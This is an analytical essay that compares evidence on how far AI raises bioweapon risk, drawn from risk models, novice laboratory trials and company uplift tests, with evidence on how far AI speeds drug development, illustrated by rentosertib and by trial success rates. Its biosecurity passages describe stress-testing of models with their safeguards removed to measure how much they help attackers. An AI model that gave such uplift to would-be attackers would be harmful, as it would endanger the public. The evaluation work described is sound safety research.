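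The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the two ranges overlap. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave their own figures. Their middle estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths. These figures are useful support for his estimate, but they aren't fully independent because the reviewers were responding to his model and evidence.

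### The same probability with different stakes

Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. In Righetti's scenario, about 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic, and the remaining year might have millions of deaths. His central assumption is that an attack that becomes an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

Two people could therefore agree on everything AI does for an attacker and still disagree about the danger. If both put the chance of an epidemic at 1% a year, but one expects it to kill 100,000 people and the other 10 million, their expected losses are 1,000 and 100,000 deaths a year. They disagree about how deadly the disease could be and how well society would respond, which another laboratory trial of AI would not settle.

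*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an online essay, argues that AI would increase the risk of human extinction even if every model refused to help attackers. Its author thinks humanity doesn't yet know how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but will probably learn within a hundred years. If AI fits a century of scientific progress into a decade, humanity could learn how by 2036. The author says researchers couldn't advance biology in general without also learning the dangerous parts.

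The author accepts that the same progress could improve medicine, but believes that short-term medical gains don't outweigh a risk of extinction. This is consistent, because both forecasts are based on the same assumption about the speed of science and differ in what is at stake.

However, faster progress does not necessarily increase the total risk. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 9.5% over a century, about the same as a risk of 1% a year over a decade (9.6%). The essay concedes that 2036 with AI may be no more dangerous than 2126 without it, but its author worries that people would have less time to notice each danger and prepare for it. One reader objected that this assumes AI speeds up biology but not the work of managing it. The objection has some force, since AI could help with screening and monitoring, but passing laws and building stockpiles also take time. Anyone who thinks slow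 institutions will delay new medicines has reason to expect them to delay these precautions too.

Another reader called the essay "an isolated demand for rigor", meaning that its author applies to AI a standard that people don't apply to other technologies. The reader guessed that the internet has at least quadrupled the relevant risks, yet few people would have shut it down in 1995 for that reason. The comparison is a fair test of consistency. The author could reply that AI speeds up science far more than the internet did, but that assumes rapid progress in medicine too.

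### Which premises justify the difference

Righetti's main scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Esvelt writes that vaccines save millions of lives each year. If the number is three million, AI would have to increase it by only 0.4% to offset the added deaths. On these central estimates, the expected harm is larger than the benefit only if medicine gains almost nothing from AI. Someone who accepts these estimates can still think the danger is greater if they give weight to much worse outcomes, such as extinction or the upper end of Righetti's range (about 300,000 expected deaths a year), but they should then say how likely they think those outcomes are.

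Attackers don't need approval, as developers of new cures do, and this well-documented difference justifies expecting some kinds of harm before most new cures. The claim that attackers have an advantage over defenders is also well supported when a disease is contagious and the response is slow, though early detection would reduce that advantage. The claim that one successful attack is enough remains only an assertion without an estimate of how many people would try, and the record of past attacks suggests very few would. AI's ability to help partly trained people and speed up science as a whole is a good reason to expect more risk, but an equally good reason to expect more medical progress.

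## What trials show about AI help with laboratory work

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published tests that found no significant gain from AI, but the participants only looked up information and wrote plans. To test whether AI can coach beginners through practical work, a research nonprofit called Active Site had 153 of them work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half with AI and half without. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. AI made no clear difference to how many people finished the work, but so few finished that the trial could not rule out a useful effect.

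### The Active Site trial

Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four in five participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques, though half had backgrounds in biological subjects and probably knew more theory than most people. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

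Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without help from another person. They could try as often as they liked. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it was good enough. The researchers used models without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

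All five tasks were ordinary molecular biology. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Medical researchers use these techniques routinely, but Active Site chose them because someone trying to build a dangerous virus would need related skills. The researchers announced before the trial that their main measure would be completion of all three core tasks. The table gives the success rates, most of them from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain summary of the trial.

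| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where it was almost statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. This is fairly good evidence that AI helped with one practical skill, although comparing several tasks sometimes produces a significant result by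 chance.

The success rates for growing cells are also evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected this task to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded.

More than four in five people in each group failed to assemble DNA, and bad advice from the models contributed to the failures among AI users. People have to choose the right pieces and materials before starting the manual work, and the models often got these wrong. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the correct ones. The models therefore failed at the kind of reasoning they are supposed to be good at. Better models could correct that even if users' manual skills stayed the same.

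### What nine successes can rule out

The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well about three times in four. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to about two and a half times that rate.

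The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 19% of people would complete the core without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. So few people succeeded that the trial was much less sensitive than planned. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would be 73%. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help.

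The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (under the model's assumptions, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in that range). The probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance. Other versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates.

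The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. More AI users than other participants completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA, so AI users led on 21 out of 22. (Active Site's summary counts 16 out of 17.) The pattern is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further.

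Partial progress like this is more useful to an honest beginner, who can ask a teacher about the rest, than to an attacker, who gains nothing without finishing. But an attacker may have longer than eight weeks, and the researchers think people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually.

The trial was a reasonable test of Amodei's idea that AI could guide someone through a long process as technical support does. AI users sent an average of 23 messages a day over the eight weeks. Those who used AI more or sent it more pictures did no better at growing cells, though this may be because people who were struggling asked for more help. Two in five AI users never sent a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something. Over time, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without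 it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Active Site left out several things an attacker would have to do. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. We therefore can't use the 6.6% success rate among participants without AI to estimate what share of beginners could make a weapon, though it does suggest that a few determined beginners can learn a good deal from the internet in eight weeks.

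*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with a result more favourable to AI. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five who had an OpenAI model succeeded, as did one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and two. (The paper gives the internet group's total as three, which doesn't match its own account of the attempts.) If AI made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would still fall in the AI group about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show how people would do working alone.

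The Los Alamos researchers were more interested in how people used the AI than in the score. An earlier version that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version used in the trial didn't do this, but some participants said reading its long answers slowed the work down.

### Larger gains at a computer

AI helped beginners far more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, reports on 57 novices who answered difficult biology questions or wrote code for biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI had an accuracy of just over 17%, about three and a half times the roughly 5% for those with only the internet. The researchers describe the AI group as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure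 is a ratio of odds.

Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On one virology test, novices averaged 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts averaged 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI turns a novice into an expert, or how well the experts would have done with AI.

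The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% on its own, while novices with AI scored 25%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some probably rejected correct ones because they couldn't tell which were right. Measuring the model alone would therefore have overestimated what these users could achieve with it.

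AI gave no advantage on a long design task for which the researchers gave both groups the most important scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that much of AI's usual advantage came from finding such papers. The result is only weak evidence for this, because some models refused to help with the task and the participants' instructions were missing a section. If the researchers are right, specialists would gain less from AI's help with finding papers in their own field, where they already know the literature, than in a neighbouring one.

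Together, the study and the Active Site trial show that AI help that improves answers to written questions does not reliably improve laboratory work. One reason is that experts write most test questions, in technical language and with all the relevant details, while a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. Beginners are also poor judges of the answers, and acting on a wrong one can waste a week in the laboratory. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45% accuracy.

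Drug researchers already have the practical skills to use good answers from AI, so someone who cites the computer study as a warning about weapons should also accept it as some evidence that AI can speed up drug research. Someone who uses the Active Site trial to dismiss the danger from novices should expect AI to give only modest help to students learning the same techniques.

### What company tests measure

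Amodei's statement that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" by mid-2025 refers to Anthropic's own measurements, but he doesn't say which ones. By then, Anthropic had run several trials that gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial for Claude 4 had two groups of eight to ten people. One group used only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other companies it examined.

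The computer study describes the gains in Anthropic's trials as notable and says they contributed to the company's decision to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic was less certain than Amodei's phrase suggests. It called the decision "precautionary and provisional", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

AI can improve a plan without doubling or tripling the chance of carrying it out. Active Site's participants could use Claude 4 in a laboratory that same summer, and AI help made them an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with an upper limit of 2.35. That range includes a doubling but not a tripling. If Amodei meant success in the laboratory, the best public evidence for novices suggests that a tripling was too high. If he meant success at planning, his figure may be right, but it is less alarming.

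Later tests with trained biologists show why one kind of success is hard to turn into the other. Companies report these tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by asking biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience to write a complete plan for a difficult, published virology procedure in 16 hours. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

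| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better plans than six biologists who had only the internet. But even the best plan contained two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. The group using the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than the Opus 4.5 group, perhaps because they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours, or because ten people are too few for a reliable average.

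If every plan fails, the plans alone can't show how much AI raised the chance of success, because that depends on how well people find and fix the mistakes. Suppose AI cuts the number of critical failures from seven to four. Someone with a 50% chance of fixing each one would go from a 0.8% chance of fixing them all to 6.3%, an eightfold increase. Someone with a 90% chance of fixing each one would go from 48% to 66%, which is only 1.4 times higher but a much bigger gain in percentage points.

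In a second test, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical attack, and graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. According to the card, Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so a like-for-like comparison would use the same baseline for AI's benefits to medicine.

### Can AI stand in for a specialist?

In one test for its Claude Mythos 5 card, published in June 2026, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI and asked the pairs to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. After 16 hours, two of the three non-specialist pairs had outscored all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

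The graders estimated that such a plan would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. By that estimate, the teams were about 36 times faster, assuming eight-hour days. But nobody did the same job without AI, so the comparison depends on the graders' judgement. It also covers only the planning. If the project then needed 500 working days of experiments, the total would fall from 572.5 days to 502, making the whole project only 1.14 times faster.

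When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three others, the specialists did slightly better. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so the change in ranking means little. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought they could not have done the task without the model. Both exercises suggest that AI let trained biologists write good plans outside their own speciality.

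Anthropic included this exercise in its assessment of weapons risk, and for Mythos 5 it called the result the strongest sign in any single test that the model might help people develop new weapons. The company thus treats evidence of benefit as evidence of danger, as consistency requires when both depend on the same skill. Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the world's few leading weapons specialists, because it rarely had new ideas, judged plans poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. By the same reasoning, those weaknesses would also limit its use in discovering medicines. Amodei's forecast of a compressed century assumes much more capable AI, so the weaknesses don't refute it, but they do show how far the models still had to improve.

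*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's decision but criticises the evidence for it. The reviewers point out that the evidence depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. Two of the three chemists among the experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero for usefulness.

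The biologists typically rated both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 two out of four, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Several people who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may simply fail to notice its errors outside their own field. Anthropic saw that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. So novices have more to learn from AI but experts can use its answers better, which fits Moulange's view that people in between may gain most. That would help both research teams that cannot hire every kind of specialist and hostile groups with some training.

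### The missing trials with experts

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) demonstrates more directly what AI can do in a well-run laboratory. It describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 model improved a routine procedure for copying DNA. The model proposed changes, scientists at the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio tried them, and the model used the results to propose more. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of starting material.

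The scientists followed the model's suggestions without steering it, so the experiment tested GPT-5's ideas, not how much better scientists work with AI. A team of scientists with the same time and no AI might have improved the procedure too, perhaps by nearly as much. Most of the gain came from one simple change, and OpenAI doesn't expect the more original change to replace the standard method in most laboratories. Several promising changes had smaller effects when the scientists retested them.

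The result still matters because GPT-5 found improvements that worked in real experiments. Trained people carried out its instructions, which may be why better advice helped here when it did so little for Active Site's beginners. But the procedure also suited AI unusually well, because each experiment took a day or two and gave a clear number, whereas a drug trial can take years to show whether an idea was good. A 79-fold increase in yield also does not make research 79 times faster, and it would help very little in a laboratory that already had enough copies of its DNA.

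OpenAI also had a robot carry out one of the improved versions. The relative improvement was nearly the same as when scientists did the work by hand, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many successful colonies of bacteria. The robot could therefore help compare methods, though it was still a poor replacement for a skilled scientist.

A trial of trained scientists working in a laboratory with and without AI would settle the question, but none appears to have been published. Hopes for medicine and fears about state programmes and insiders both depend on experts, yet the best laboratory evidence concerns people with almost no experience. Active Site's novices gained little from AI and the novices in the computer study gained a lot, but neither result shows how much experts would gain.

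Righetti, who worked on both the Active Site trial and the risk model, writes in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that trials with experts are harder. Experts are more difficult to recruit, and the quality of original research is harder to judge than whether someone has followed a known method. Money is less of an obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but it also needed four people's full attention for more than a year. A company could avoid dangerous subjects by running a similar trial on ordinary drug research, and the results would be useful evidence about both benefits and risks.

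### How far the 2025 results still apply

AI companies released four new leading models while Active Site's trial was still running, and AI has improved a great deal since. Mythos 5.1, working alone, scored 58% on the virology test where novices with AI averaged 28% in 2025. Anthropic says its Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The upper limits from the Active Site trial therefore apply to mid-2025 models and to people who were still learning to use them, not to what AI can do for beginners now.

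Newer models should make fewer mistakes in choosing DNA and materials, so AI could have improved most on the task where it did worst in that trial. A better model still cannot do the manual work for a beginner or make cells grow faster. Anthropic's testers also continued to find overconfident advice and serious errors in 2026, which a beginner would struggle to notice.

Safeguards have also changed. In the computer study, 90% of participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards had made it hard to get what they needed. Anthropic has since blocked its public Fable 5 model from much of professional biology. Because of such restrictions, honest students and attackers may both get less help from a public model than trial participants get from the same model with its safeguards removed.

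The success rates of people without AI should go out of date more slowly, and nobody knew them before the trial. Future researchers can use them to work out how many participants they need and to compare with new results. Righetti would like a trial like this every six months, and Active Site says it is committed to repeating the work, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published.

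A repeat of the 2025 trial could change the argument considerably. In Righetti's risk model, future AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. Nothing in the trial comes close to an elevenfold gain, so anyone who expects one is relying on later improvements in AI. They may be right. But AI that good at teaching practical biology could also train many more people to work in medical research, and a forecast of the danger should allow for that benefit.

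## What AI has changed in drug development

There is little sign yet that AI is bringing new drugs to patients sooner or in greater numbers. AI has shortened the design of some drugs from several years to about 18 months, but it has not clearly shortened clinical trials. As of early December 2026, no drug with an AI-designed molecule appears to have won approval. Few such drugs have had time to finish testing, though, so we can't yet tell how large the benefit will be.

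### Where the time and money go

A new medicine usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a target to approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing drugs. The target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug acts on. Clinical trials take a median of 8.3 years, and only about 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 are approved.

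The table divides this path into stages. The times and failure rates for trials and official review cover 2011 to 2020 and come from a 2021 study by BIO, the trade association of US biotechnology companies. The costs, and all the figures for the first two stages, come from an industry model that Paul and colleagues published in 2010, so today's costs are probably higher.

| Stage | Time | Cost of one project | Projects that fail | Has AI shortened it? |
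|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 4.5 years | $14 million | 49% | Yes, in some projects |
| Final laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | $5 million | 31% | No clear evidence |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $15 million | 48% | No clear evidence |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $40 million | 71% | No clear evidence |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $150 million | 42% | No clear evidence |
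| Official review | 1.3 years | $40 million | 9% | No clear evidence |

The stages add up to 16 years, slightly above the usual range, because the two studies looked at different drugs. Including the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years, estimates of the average cost of one approved drug range from $879 million to $2.6 billion. Cancer drugs do worse than most. Their trials take 10.8 years on average, and fewer than 5% of the drugs get through all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

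The stage that AI has shortened takes up a little over a quarter of drug development time. Cutting it from 4.5 years to 1.5 would reduce the total from 16 years to 13. This would make the whole process 1.23 times faster, whereas Amodei expects a tenfold acceleration.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find both a new target and a drug for it. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the decline without stopping it, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's main trial.

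The developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a possible cause of the scarring. It then used generative AI, which proposes new molecules, to design a drug that blocks the protein. The company had a candidate ready for final safety tests about 18 months after finding the target, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, its paper on the discovery. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the usual time for this work.

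This is the main evidence that AI has shortened a stage of drug development, but nobody ran the same project without AI, and a company is more likely to publicise its fastest project than its slowest. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18 months and the reported cost of only $150,000, because both figures come from the industry. A saving of one and a half years or more is still plausible, since AI can discard many poor molecules before chemists spend time making them.

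Rentosertib reached its first human tests about 30 months after the project began, according to *AI Meets IPF*, a post by the drug's researchers. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found no serious obstacle. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that researchers recruited 71 patients at 21 sites in China for the phase 2a trial and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could continue their usual medicines.

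*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Medicine*) reports the results of a trial designed mainly to check the drug's safety. During treatment, 71% of patients in the placebo group had at least one medical problem, compared with up to 83% in the other groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium among the problems linked to the drug.

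The more exciting result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It normally falls as the disease progresses. Among the 18 patients on the highest dose, it rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). Among the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 mL (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL.

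The two groups therefore differ by about 119 mL, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about zero to 240 mL. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but it looks borderline at best, and it comes from the highest dose, which was the most successful of three. Quality-of-life findings were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, although patients on that dose reported less trouble with coughing. Twelve weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years, and earlier drugs for it have failed late in testing. Xu and colleagues want longer trials with more patients from around the world.

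The next steps have been slower than the first. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reported a plan for a global trial of about 270 patients, possibly starting in the second half of 2025. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase 3 trial in July 2026 and gave rentosertib to the first patient that September. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine. BIO's figures imply that a drug entering phase 3 has about a 52% chance of approval, and rentosertib's chance may be lower because it reached phase 3 on so little evidence.

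People first took rentosertib around the start of 2022, so the project must have begun in about 2019. If regulators approve the drug in 2029 or 2030, it will have taken 10 or 11 years from start to approval, which is at the fast end of the usual range.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The most widely cited count of AI-discovered drugs is by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024). They reviewed the projects of more than 100 companies founded to use AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of these, 24 had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 had succeeded, a rate of about 87%. Ten had completed phase 2 by then, and four had succeeded, a rate of 40%. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes the phase 1 rate as higher than the industry's usual rate and the phase 2 rate as ordinary.

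*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design for difficult cancer targets, gives a persuasive explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a molecule and how their bodies absorb and eliminate it. Phase 2 tests the hypothesis that acting on the molecule's target will treat the disease. AI may therefore have become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and processes well, without getting much better at understanding disease.

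The samples are too small to prove this. With 21 successes in 24, the true phase 1 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, which is still better than the historical 40% to 65%. With four successes in ten, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, a range that runs from well below the historical rate to well above it. The phase 2 comparison also depends on which historical rate is used, since reviewers usually put it at about 40%, while BIO puts it at 29%.

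If AI-discovered drugs maintained those two success rates and then did as well as other drugs in phase 3 and regulatory review, about 18% of those entering phase 1 would win approval, more than twice the usual 7.9%. This would be a large benefit even if no trial became shorter. But roughly half of the increase comes from the phase 2 result, which is based on four drugs.

Selection may also explain some of the success in phase 1. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an objection from Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI projects concern diseases and kinds of chemistry that researchers already understand well. Drugs from such projects are less likely to cause safety problems, whether or not AI is used to design them. A fair comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with an ordinary one aimed at a similar target, and none of these counts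 does that.

"AI-discovered" has no settled meaning. Jayatunga and colleagues counted new molecules that AI had designed, vaccines, old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and drugs that people had designed for targets found by AI. They included only drugs from companies founded to use AI, although large drug companies use it too. If researchers counted every project in which AI had played some part, they would soon include most new drugs, and we could learn little about AI from the success rate.

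Reviews as recent as *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) still repeat the figures from the end of 2023, so a newer count would help. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2025) is less encouraging about the whole record, concluding that AI-assisted drugs have progressed through trials at much the same rate as others. *Computer-aided drug discovery* also warns against taking its list of AI-assisted drugs in trials as evidence that AI improves success rates.

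### Failures, and the wait for an approval

Several well-known projects have already ended. DSP-1181, one of the first drugs designed with AI to enter trials, had a good safety record in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often make such decisions because of competition or strategy rather than problems with the molecule. Anyone counting successes has to decide whether to count a drug like this as having passed phase 1.

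*AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical failures, describes other disappointments. Recursion's REC-994 had limited effect in patients. Exscientia stopped work on a drug after a competitor's results suggested that the drug's approach would not work well. BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its leading drug failed. These cases fit the idea that AI has not yet solved the problem of choosing the right target. They don't show that AI makes drugs worse, because about seven in ten drugs fail phase 2 anyway.

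Whether regulators have approved an AI-discovered drug depends on the definition. Baricitinib counts if the definition includes new uses for old drugs. In early 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to identify this existing arthritis drug as a possible treatment for COVID. The FDA authorized it for emergency use that November and fully approved it for COVID in 2022. The process was very fast, largely because doctors already knew how safe the drug was and how much to give.

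Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the closest to approval among drugs with new molecules. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a phase 3 trial against Sotyktu, a rival drug, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. AJMC (2025) reported that in earlier phase 3 trials, more than half of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin by week 16.

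AI was only partly responsible for the drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, the American company that developed the drug before Takeda bought it, relied heavily on software that uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. Machine learning played a supporting role, and chemists chose and tested the molecules. AI also did not find the target, a protein called TYK2, which Sotyktu also acts on. Approval would therefore be good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better drug for a known target, but weak evidence that AI can discover new ways to treat disease.

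The lack of approvals is unsurprising because drugs take an average of 10.5 years from the start of phase 1 to approval, and the 75 drugs that Jayatunga and colleagues counted entered trials between 2015 and 2023. At the usual success rate, about six would eventually be approved, mostly in the late 2020s or the 2030s. If AI doubled that rate, about 12 would be approved, but most of those approvals would still be in the future. It is therefore too early to conclude from the lack of approvals that AI has achieved nothing in medicine. Enthusiasts who treat the 75 drugs as future cures are also mistaken, because most will probably fail.

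### More ideas than anyone can test

AI may be helping researchers in ways that the record of AI-designed drugs doesn't show. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists from many fields for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research.

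Nearly half of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work, Codreanu told Scientific American. A scientist who works 45 hours a week, saves seven and spends a quarter of those seven on checking gains 5.25 hours and works about 13% faster. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited people through online panels and may have attracted unusually keen users of AI. The estimates also come from the scientists themselves, who may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

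The survey's most relevant finding for medicine is that AI produces ideas faster than scientists can test them. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also describes testing as the new bottleneck, even though the company has an interest in claiming faster progress.

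Mathematicians can check a proof on a computer, but biologists usually have to make something and see what it does. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats mathematics as an early view of what happens when AI can do every step of research at machine speed. Biology is a long way from that. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that machines can so far automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry; work with animals is much harder to automate.

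A longer queue of ideas is useful only if it helps researchers choose better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and one in 20 works. If AI gives it 100 ideas to choose from and it picks 20 at random, it will still average one success a year. If AI also helps it pick ideas that are twice as likely to work, it will average two. Codreanu expects AI to help with this choice, but he says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the survey did not measure how good the ideas in the queue are. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. This resembles Bender's complaint about AI-discovered drugs, since safer projects succeed more often but are less likely to lead to a new kind of treatment.

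### Could better prediction shorten clinical trials?

Demis Hassabis has said that designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) quotes him and Amodei as examples of optimism among the people building AI. Ten years is much longer than companies usually spend on design, and close to the time for the whole development process, including trials in people. His prediction is ambitious but believable if he means only design, though patients would still have to wait for the trials. If he means the whole process, nearly all testing in people would have to disappear.

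Agrawal and colleagues, who are economists, think AI's effect on science could be large or small. Their model calculates progress by multiplying together how good researchers are at asking questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them, so doubling any one of these doubles progress. But they warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall progress for a long time. They cite work by the economist Charles Jones, in which even unlimited automation of all thinking work would raise economic output by only 50%, because other tasks would limit it.

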